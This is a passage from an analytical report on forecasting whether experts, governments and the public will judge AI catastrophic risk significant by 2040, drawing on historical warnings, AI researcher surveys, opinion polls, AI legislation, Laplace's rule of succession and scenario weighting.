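One question is too little evidence to justify dividing these estimates by three, even though the survey's median for 2025 was about three times too high. Traders have also underestimated public concern. In late 2025, a Manifold market gave a 22% chance that at least 1% of Americans would name technology in a Gallup poll before the end of the year, and in December 1% did. That was still below the 2% that some people had forecast.

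## How often experts and governments come to accept a warning

Experts and governments record their judgements in scientific assessments, treaties and laws, so counting how often they have accepted a warning should be easier than tracing public opinion. But of two well-known collections of past warnings, one suggests that nearly all alarms are unfounded, and the other that the authorities usually heed warnings too late.

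### Two collections of old warnings

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong used structured analogies to predict how the alarm over man-made climate change would turn out. In this method, researchers collect similar past situations and base their forecast on how those ended. Green and Armstrong searched the literature, asked experts with different viewpoints to nominate cases, and screened the nominations against stated criteria, according to their procedure as quoted in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (Gelman, 2013).

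Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* counts a case only if the alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment, was endorsed by experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. Of 71 proposed cases, 26 qualified, and Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 26 alarming forecasts had been accurate.

The European Environment Agency, which advises the EU, started with known hazards and looked back at the warnings about them. Its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more, including leaded petrol and climate change. For the first volume, the editors wanted hazards whose effects were known well enough to judge how governments had handled them. In most of these cases, governments had acted years or decades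 after the first credible warning. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the harm done by asbestos dust. Britain banned white asbestos, the last type in use, in 1999.

Most hazards were included in *Late Lessons* because they had done serious harm, so it is not surprising that the warnings about them were right. Green's criteria allow warnings that came true, but they admit only forecasts of catastrophe, which can be wrong even when the danger is real. The people who judged the cases also had positions to defend. Armstrong, Green and Soon used the project in testimony to the US Congress against the case for climate regulation (*Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, 2011), and the European agency exists to support environmental policy. Gelman liked the idea of structured analogies but thought Green and Armstrong had carried it out badly.

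The same warning can be judged differently, as the case of mercury in fish shows. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), which Green co-wrote, lists it among the 26 false alarms, on the grounds that campaigners had wrongly extrapolated from high doses to very low ones. The 2013 volume of *Late Lessons* has a chapter on Minamata, the Japanese town where mercury from a chemical factory poisoned thousands of people who ate the local fish. Both judgements could be correct, because the first concerns ordinary meals and the second severe pollution. But anyone who records the warning only as "mercury in fish is dangerous" has to score it as either correct or a false alarm.

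The European volume also contains a study of false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms, including the 1976 swine flu vaccination. Many of the others were real risks or still undecided. Another pair of researchers, by contrast, found no true alarms among the 26 they examined.

Selection can produce both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 30 are right and 70 wrong, and governments act in time on 20 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. A historian of disasters finds the ten right warnings that governments ignored and concludes that warnings are right and nobody listens. A historian of scares finds the 90 warnings that no disaster followed. If this historian calls all 90 false, they are wrong about 20, where the danger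 was real and governments prevented the harm, as some people believe happened with the year-2000 bug. Neither historian finds that governments acted on half of the warnings.

A forecast about judgement in 2040 needs the rate at which experts and governments come to accept warnings, and Green and Armstrong's project provides a version of that rate. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) reports that 23 of the 26 alarms the project studied, spread over two hundred years, led to government action. That is 88%, with a margin of error from about 70% to 98% if the cases were independent. The figure counts what governments did, so even people who think all the alarms were mistaken can use it.

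The collection's rate is too high to use as a base rate for warnings in general. The collection includes only alarms that experts and politicians endorsed, so it omits warnings that nobody in power took up. The rate suits a warning that already has such endorsement, as AI risk arguably does. "Action" can also mean anything from a leaflet to a ban.

### From first warning to binding law

The time between a warning and a law varies widely, as does the order of events. The table gives rough dates for three warnings that most experts came to accept.

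| Danger | First scientific warning | Broad expert agreement | Binding law | Years from warning to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | 13 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925 | about 1980 | 1973 | 48 |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1995 | 1997 | 32 |

In two of the three cases, governments acted before the experts agreed. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons from most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. An international panel organised by NASA concluded only in 1988 that these gases were the main cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

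American public-health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when the Surgeon General called a conference on it. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency first ordered refiners to reduce the lead. It acted partly because of the health warning and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to meet other pollution rules. Experts came to agree later that low doses were harmful, helped by a 1979 study in which children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and the last country to sell it, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

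For climate change, the table counts from a 1965 warning by President Johnson's science advisers. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, concluded that people were having a discernible influence on the climate. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions in 1997, 32 years after the warning. Counting to 2005, when the protocol took effect, would make the wait 40 years, and starting from Svante Arrhenius's 1896 calculation of the greenhouse effect would make it more than a century.

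For AI, too, the delay between a warning and its acceptance depends on which warning you start from. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might lose control of machines that pursued the wrong purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the EU adopted its AI Act, whose preamble mentions problems of control, in 2024. The delay was 64 years from Wiener's warning but ten from Bostrom's book, so a forecaster can choose a "typical" delay to support almost any forecast.

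Governments can also reverse a judgement without new evidence. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States left the later Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after a change of president and with little change in the science. A forecast that a particular government will judge AI risk significant on a given day in 2040 therefore depends partly on who is expected to be in office.

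### A warning that faded

Experts sometimes accept a warning quickly and then drop it. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to halt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the new microbes might spread disease. Scientists agreed on precautions at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. In 1976, two years after the warning, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made strict precautions a condition of its grants.

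Congress debated several bills on the subject and passed none. Laboratories carried out the experiments without any known disaster, and many of the scientists who had called for caution decided they had overestimated the danger. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

This case is the closest of the four to AI in one respect, because the people who raised the alarm worked in the field. A forecaster who in 1976 gave an 85% chance that biologists would still consider these experiments a grave danger in 1990 would have been wrong. But biologists could repeat much the same experiments for years and learn that they were safe. AI developers keep building more capable systems, so years without a disaster would be weaker evidence that the next system is safe.

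### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It carried out the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table combines all four surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Want society to prioritise safety research more | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
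|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 10% (different wording) |

The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and the 70% for 2023 comes from DailyAI. The figures for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

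Nearly all of the rise in researchers' support for safety research happened between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The American public's worry about AI jumped a year later. A forecast in 2022 that most researchers would still want more safety research at the end of 2024 would have been correct, with the share 22 percentage points above half. However, two and a half years is a short time to test whether support lasts.

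The jump in the last column is less dramatic than it looks. The earlier figures are for an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while the 10% is for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 2023 survey also asked this second question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, so the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points.

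People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers say 5% or less, 48 say 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If three researchers move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, although the other 97 haven't changed their answers and the mean has risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

A 10% threshold for "significant" would be a poor choice for these researchers, because about half of them fall on each side of it. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question in 2024 gave at least 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Hanania,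 in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so most researchers would meet a 5% threshold, but only about a quarter would meet a 25% one.

Few researchers seem to put extinction at the top of their worries. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

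Researchers are even further from agreeing to slow down. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than today's, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Shah's condition is that researchers agree nobody should build superintelligent AI until someone has solved a named safety problem, which goes much further than supporting extra research.

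In October 2026, almost 40% of AI researchers in a poll by the website Cybernews wanted to slow the most advanced systems, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. The poll had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could account for the difference from the earlier 34%, and it asked a different question.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

The 2024 invitations went to 19,874 email addresses. About 10% of the recipients replied, compared with 15% in 2023, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. One reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

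If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey could greatly overstate how common their view is. Suppose 51% of the people who replied in 2024 put the danger at 10% or more, but only 30% of those who didn't reply would have. With a 10% response rate, the true share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 32%. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared response rates and found them similar for most groups. This suggests that the mix of respondents was close to the mix of people invited, but worried and unworried researchers within each group could still have replied at different rates.

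A steady bias in who replies would distort the level of concern more than the trend. If worried researchers were always twice as likely to reply, a real rise in worry would still show up in the results. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, which makes it harder to assume that the bias stayed the same.

Other gaps in the sample could make researchers look calmer than they are. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company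 researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys like these may also attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. They might expect powerful AI sooner without being more afraid of it.

Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. Answers about extinction vary less with wording. AI Impacts used four versions of the question in 2023, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But a similar survey by Zhang and colleagues, which AI Impacts mentions, found a median of 2%.

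### The same definition as Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave lower numbers for a more precisely defined disaster. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which is close to the Metaculus definition. The panel's answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended on how fast AI would advance by 2030.

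| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the threshold for a significant risk is 5% by 2100, the median expert would judge AI risk significant after rapid progress but not after slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. These experts' judgement in 2040 may therefore depend more on which kind of AI exists by then than on new arguments about safety.

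Metaculus users put AI's share of all catastrophic risk at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for each panelist by dividing their estimate of AI risk by their estimate of risk from all causes. The median among experts was roughly 30% with slow AI progress and 67% with rapid progress. AI's share can be large even when total risk is small, so a threshold based on the share would be much easier to meet than one based on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

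Other experts give far higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two panels very likely had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

### What governments have done about AI

Governments have already said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, which is the weakest form of acceptance. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen called for caution and invited the leading AI companies to talks on how the EU could help them control the pace of development. Statements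 like these are easy to make, and the next leader can drop them without changing a law.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is better evidence than a speech that a government takes the risk seriously, because it names things the companies are supposed to do, but it is not legally binding.

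Some governments have also imposed binding duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. Illinois has a law that requires audits. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, although developers must register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). At the end of 2026, most of New York's duties will therefore be law but not yet in force, so a forecast that New York would "pass" a law by then would resolve differently from a forecast that it would "have a law in force".

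These laws have much lower thresholds for harm than Metaculus does. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A legislature can therefore require companies to guard against AI disasters without judging that AI threatens a tenth of humanity.

Enforcement is the hardest standard of acceptance to meet, and the EU has only recently gained the power to meet it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers show what worried EU legislators when they passed the Act, and the current Commission's use of them would show whether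 it shares those worries.

Under the stricter claim for governments, ten G20 countries would have to make developers test whether their systems could cause mass deaths and withhold those that fail. Governments are still far from this. France, Germany and Italy arguably meet the testing requirement through the AI Act, if its risk assessments count as testing. But the Act doesn't set a fixed test that a model must pass before release. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the Commission can choose to step in.

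### When will a government block a release?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

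Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The binding order didn't count as a yes because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would call it a government restricting AI because of its dangers. Knowing about it might have moved the panelists' forecasts either way, since some would have taken it as a sign that officials were ready to step in, and others as a sign that officials prefer to wait until a model is out.

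Panelists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI had become dangerous enough to justify one. They named the EU's Article 93 powers as the earliest likely means. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release. If they are right, a well-run industry could go years without a government restriction, even if everyone involved considered the risk serious.

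An accident could settle this argument, much as the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 hastened the Montreal agreement. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts also saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% by that year. A single restriction after an accident would still be weak evidence of how AI risk will be judged in 2040, since a government could impose it in 2029 and lift it in 2031.

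### How often policy follows opinion

If voters become convinced that AI is dangerous, governments may follow, but not reliably. Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%; the rest were unclear. The more often quoted figure, that policy moved with opinion about two thirds of the time, leaves out the cases where policy didn't change. An estimate of the chance that a law will pass has to include those cases, because no law passed in them.

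Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found similar inertia in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. When a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years about 30% of the time. When 80% wanted it, the government did so only about 43% of the time. These figures don't depend on the paper's more famous conclusion, that rich Americans get their way and others don't. That conclusion is disputed, partly because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things.

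American states aren't much more responsive. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with public opinion in each state and found that policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Policy matched opinion more often on issues the public heard a lot about.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. On Gilens and Page's figures, a typical proposal with that much support would have a 30% to 43% chance of becoming policy within four years. This bill's chance is probably lower because it is far more drastic than most proposals, many respondents may have been hearing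 of it for the first time, and so few voters name AI as a leading problem that a member of Congress can oppose it at little risk.

Legislative inertia makes laws hard to repeal as well as hard to pass. Once a legislature has passed an AI safety law, opponents need a majority to repeal it, even if the public has lost interest. A law passed in 2028 could easily still be in force in 2040, when few people remember why it exists. A forecaster who treats laws as evidence that AI risk is judged significant would have to decide whether such a law still counts.

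## From base rates to a probability for 2040

Turning past cases into a probability for 2040 takes a few lines of arithmetic, but choosing the inputs is harder. Some of the rates below come from polls, and the rest are illustrations. Anyone who disagrees with a rate can replace it and recalculate.

### An event with no precedent

Shah asked when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. That had apparently never happened by 2020, so there was no past frequency to start from. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a probability even in such cases. If something hasn't happened in N years, the rule puts its chance of happening next year at 1/(N + 2), and its chance of happening within t years at

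t/(N + t + 1).

AI research began as a field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, 64 years before Shah's forecast. For the 20 years to 2040, the rule therefore gives 20/85, or about 24%, compared with Shah's 35%.

According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule follows from two assumptions: the event has the same unknown chance every year, and every value of that chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the outset. The second assumption implies a 50% chance in the first year. Someone using the rule at the start of 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war that year. The rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

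Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes the related point that the rule follows from assuming ignorance but doesn't justify the assumption. Another way to represent ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%, and would cut the 24% to about 13%.

Assuming a constant chance probably errs in the other direction. Shah expected the chance to rise as AI approached human-level reasoning and warning shots became more likely. When an entrant in Ought's *Competition* suggested a roughly constant yearly chance, Shah replied that consensus takes time to build, so the chance should start near zero. Another entrant expected a sudden "belief cascade", like office closures early in the Covid pandemic, when people had the evidence for a while but acted only once others did.

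Laplace knew that his rule ignores causes. He applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises (1,826,213 days), but *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts that he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Shah's extra 11 points similarly come from his beliefs about what changes researchers' minds, so they are only as reliable as those beliefs.

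The starting year matters even more. N should count only years in which the event had a real chance of happening. Shah pointed out that one could start in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which felt to him like the first real attempt to communicate with AI researchers. This gives 20/27, or 74%, because six years without a majority are much weaker evidence than 64.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends replacing the 50% chance for the first year with a more reasonable figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the same correction for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If the chance in the first year is 1/M, the chance within t years becomes t/(N + M + t − 1).

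| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 24% | 74% |
| 10% | 22% | 57% |
| 2% | 15% | 27% |

With a first-year chance of 2%, the choice of starting year changes the result by 12 percentage points instead of 50. A forecaster who can't choose between the two years can average the two results, which gives 21% in the last row and 49% in the first.

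The unit of time can also affect the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts this as a single decade and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next, while the other counts it as ten years and gets 48%. Their corrected formula, t/(N + t), gives 50% whatever the unit. For Shah's question it gives 20/84, which is still about 24%, because the unit has little effect when the record is long.

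If no majority has formed by the start of 2027, Laplace's original rule gives 13/85, or 15%, for the years to 2040. A forecaster who still says 24% then has to explain what has made agreement more likely.

### Gaining and losing a judgement

Laplace's rule gives the chance that a majority will form, but a majority can also dissolve. A two-state model allows for both. Each year, a judgement that a group doesn't hold has a chance g of appearing, and one that it does hold has a chance l of lapsing. After n years, the chance that the group holds it is

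L + (S − L) × (1 − g − l)^n, where L = g/(g + l).

S is 1 if the group holds the judgement now and 0 if it doesn't. L is the long-run chance that the group holds it, which doesn't depend on the starting state.

With an illustrative gain rate of 8% and loss rate of 3%, L is 0.08/0.11, or 73%. There are 13 years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2040, and 0.89^13 is 0.22. If the group holds the judgement now, the chance that it holds it in 2040 is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.22, or 79%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.73 − 0.73 × 0.22, or 57%.

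A group that doesn't hold the judgement now has a 66% chance of reaching it at least once before 2040 (1 − 0.92^13). A group that does hold it has a 67% chance of keeping it without a break (0.97^13). Doubling the loss rate to 6% lowers the second group's chance of holding the judgement in 2040 from 79% to 63%. That drop is smaller than the 22-point gap between the two starting states, even though the two loss rates represent very different views of how lasting opinions are.

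Even the starting state is open to dispute. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race in 2025, a little under half were concerned. If the bar is half of all adults, only the Quinnipiac poll puts the public above it. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but the difference in wording could also explain much of the gap.

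Polls can replace the illustrative rates with rough estimates. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in each year since 2021. With a bar of 50%, the public was below it in 2021 and 2022 and at or above it in the next four years. That is one gain in two opportunities and no loss in three. Laplace's rule, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), turns these counts into a gain rate of 50% and a loss rate of 20%.

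The parties provide a few more cases. Republicans reached the bar in 2023 and fell below it in 2026, while Democrats reached it in 2025. Together they had two gains in six opportunities and one loss in four. That loss was a fall from 50% to 49%, which could easily be sampling error.

The record of worry about climate change is longer. Between 2000 and 2017, the share of Americans who were worried fell below 60% and recovered at least twice. If the share was above 60% for about half of those 17 years, the yearly rate of falling below 60% and the yearly rate of recovering were both about 24%.

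| Source of the rates | Gain | Loss | 2040, if held now | 2040, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 8% | 3% | 79% | 57% |
| Illustration, double loss | 8% | 6% | 63% | 49% |
| Pew, all adults | 50% | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| Pew, the two parties | 33% | 25% | 57% | 57% |
| Climate worry | 24% | 24% | 50% | 50% |

When opinion changes this quickly, the starting state stops mattering well before 2040. The measured rates are high partly because opinion in these cases was close to the bar, so small movements across it counted as gains or losses. If 73% of the public is concerned and the bar is 50%, a lower loss rate is reasonable.

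### What is different about AI

AI differs from the older cases in several ways, and each could justify changing the rates.

Capabilities are growing quickly, which is a reason to raise the gain rate, since people may fear a machine that outperforms them more than one that assists them. But Pew's figure for all adults stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026 while AI systems improved enormously, so any effect of capability on concern hasn't been steady.

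Visible incidents should also raise the gain rate, and perhaps lower the loss rate by reminding people of the danger. Engagious, a firm that measures how audiences respond to political messages, tested this in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Its first script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and reported a sizable persuasive effect.

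People in such a test hear the whole story, whereas most voters see a headline at best. Answers to Gallup's open question barely changed after the attack. Concern can also rise without such an incident. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. The later poll took place in May 2026, two months before the attack.

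Lobbying by AI companies is a reason to lower the gain rate, especially for laws. It may have less effect on the public, because few people trust the companies. Only 27% of Americans in the Gallup and Bentley poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. CBS News (2026) found in May that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and replace workers. Some company leaders have also asked for a slowdown, so the industry doesn't always lobby in one direction.

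If concern about AI becomes partisan, large majorities will be harder to reach. Each election could also reverse the last government's judgement, which would justify raising both rates for governments. Between 2023 and 2026, Pew's figure rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. These changes cancelled out nationally, so opinion can be well on its way to dividing by party before the national figure changes. The shifts were largest at the extremes, where the figure rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans.

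Other polls disagree about how far opinion has sorted by party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship. In another poll that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), fell in between. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. A forecaster should therefore adjust more for partisanship when the claim is about how serious the risks are than when it is about human control.

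Making AI safer would raise the loss rate, especially for forecasters, whose estimates should fall as the danger does. But success may be hard to recognise, which is a reason not to adjust much for it. A decade without a disaster could mean that the safeguards work or that nothing has tested them yet. CBS News also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, so public concern might survive a real improvement in safety.

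Suppose a forecaster raises the gain rate from 8% to 12% to account for faster progress and more incidents, and the loss rate from 3% to 5% to account for partisanship and possible success. The chance that the group holds the judgement in 2040 is then 73% if it holds it now and 64% if it doesn't. The two adjustments largely cancel out in the long-run chance, but both make opinion change more often, so today's opinion has less effect on the forecast.

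### Four scenarios

Yearly rates can't easily represent a single event that changes the outlook for all later years. A forecaster can instead divide the possible futures up to 2040 into scenarios, give each a weight, and estimate the chance that a group will judge the risk significant in each one. The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping.

In the first scenario, AI causes major harm before 2040, meaning one event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, by implication, about 31% by 2035. The scenario gets a weight of 40% for the start of 2040, which is between those two figures. The other weights are guesses: 30% for continued smaller incidents, 20% for quiet progress, in which AI improves without much going wrong, and 10% for stagnation.

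*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes the panel's average forecast of 28% for slow progress by 2030. That figure can't be used as the weight for stagnation, because it is a forecast of the share of panelists who will choose the slow-progress description, and because the slow scenario includes AI that is a useful assistant.

The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. The claim about forecasters is that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 5% or more. The claim about the public is that at least half of Americans are concerned about AI ending the human race.

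| Scenario | Weight | Forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Continued incidents | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Quiet progress | 20% | 55% | 40% |
| Stagnation | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 74.5% | 65.5% |

The forecasters' sum is 0.4 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% + 0.1 × 35%. A yes would still be uncertain after major harm, because an accident that kills 50 people is weak evidence about the risk of one that kills 800 million, and governments might respond with effective controls.

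A lower bar for major harm would give the first scenario more weight. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* showed 75% for at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If major harm had a weight of 75% and the other scenarios had 15%, 7% and 3%, the forecasters' sum would be 84%. But a billion-dollar software failure might not make anyone fear a catastrophe, in which case the 90% chance of a yes in the first scenario would be too high. A forecaster who redefines a scenario has to change both its weight and the chance of a yes within it.

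Timing also matters, because alarm about a disaster in 2028 might have faded by 2040, while one in 2036 would still be fresh in people's minds. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) showed a median date of June 2036 in a copy from 2024, with a quarter of the probability before mid-2029 and a quarter after early 2051. These dates assume that a catastrophe will happen, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of major harm.

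### When the reference classes disagree

Two reference classes can give different rates because they measure different outcomes. In Green and Armstrong's collection, 88% of alarms led to government action at some time, even if governments later reversed it. A forecaster can't average that figure with a rate for laws still in force after 14 years, and should first discard or convert any class that measures a different outcome from the one being forecast.

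Suppose two reference classes remain for public concern. The probability for 2040 is 79% if opinion behaves like the illustrative model and 50% if it behaves like worry about climate change. If both classes seem equally relevant, the average is about 64%. Averaging the yearly rates first would give 55%, but that assumes opinion is halfway between stable and changeable. The forecaster is unsure which of the two it is, and has no particular reason to think it is in between.

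Pew's national figure stayed at or above 50% through three yearly changes after 2023, which favors the stable class. The chance of that was 0.97^3, or 91%, with a loss rate of 3%, and 0.76^3, or 44%, with a loss rate of 24%. Starting from equal weights, the stable class's weight rises to 0.91/(0.91 + 0.44), or about two thirds, and the combined forecast rises to 69%. Three yearly changes are little evidence, and the 2025 figure was exactly 50%, so the weights shouldn't move much further.

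A range is more honest than a single probability when people disagree about what the question means. If nobody knows whether "significant" means 1% or 10%, a single probability hides a choice that the reader might make differently. A range also suits someone who has two plausible reference classes and no good way to weigh them. But "50% to 79%" is useful only if the forecaster says which assumption produces each end. Otherwise, they can claim to have been right whatever happens. Metaculus requires a single probability, so anyone forecasting there has to decide how to weight the assumptions.

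### Testing the 85% on Metaculus

The Metaculus forecast of 85% is six points above the two-state model's 79%. Lowering the loss rate from 3% to 2% would close the gap, as would raising the gain rate from 8% to about 15%. Nobody can measure either rate accurately enough to rule out those values.

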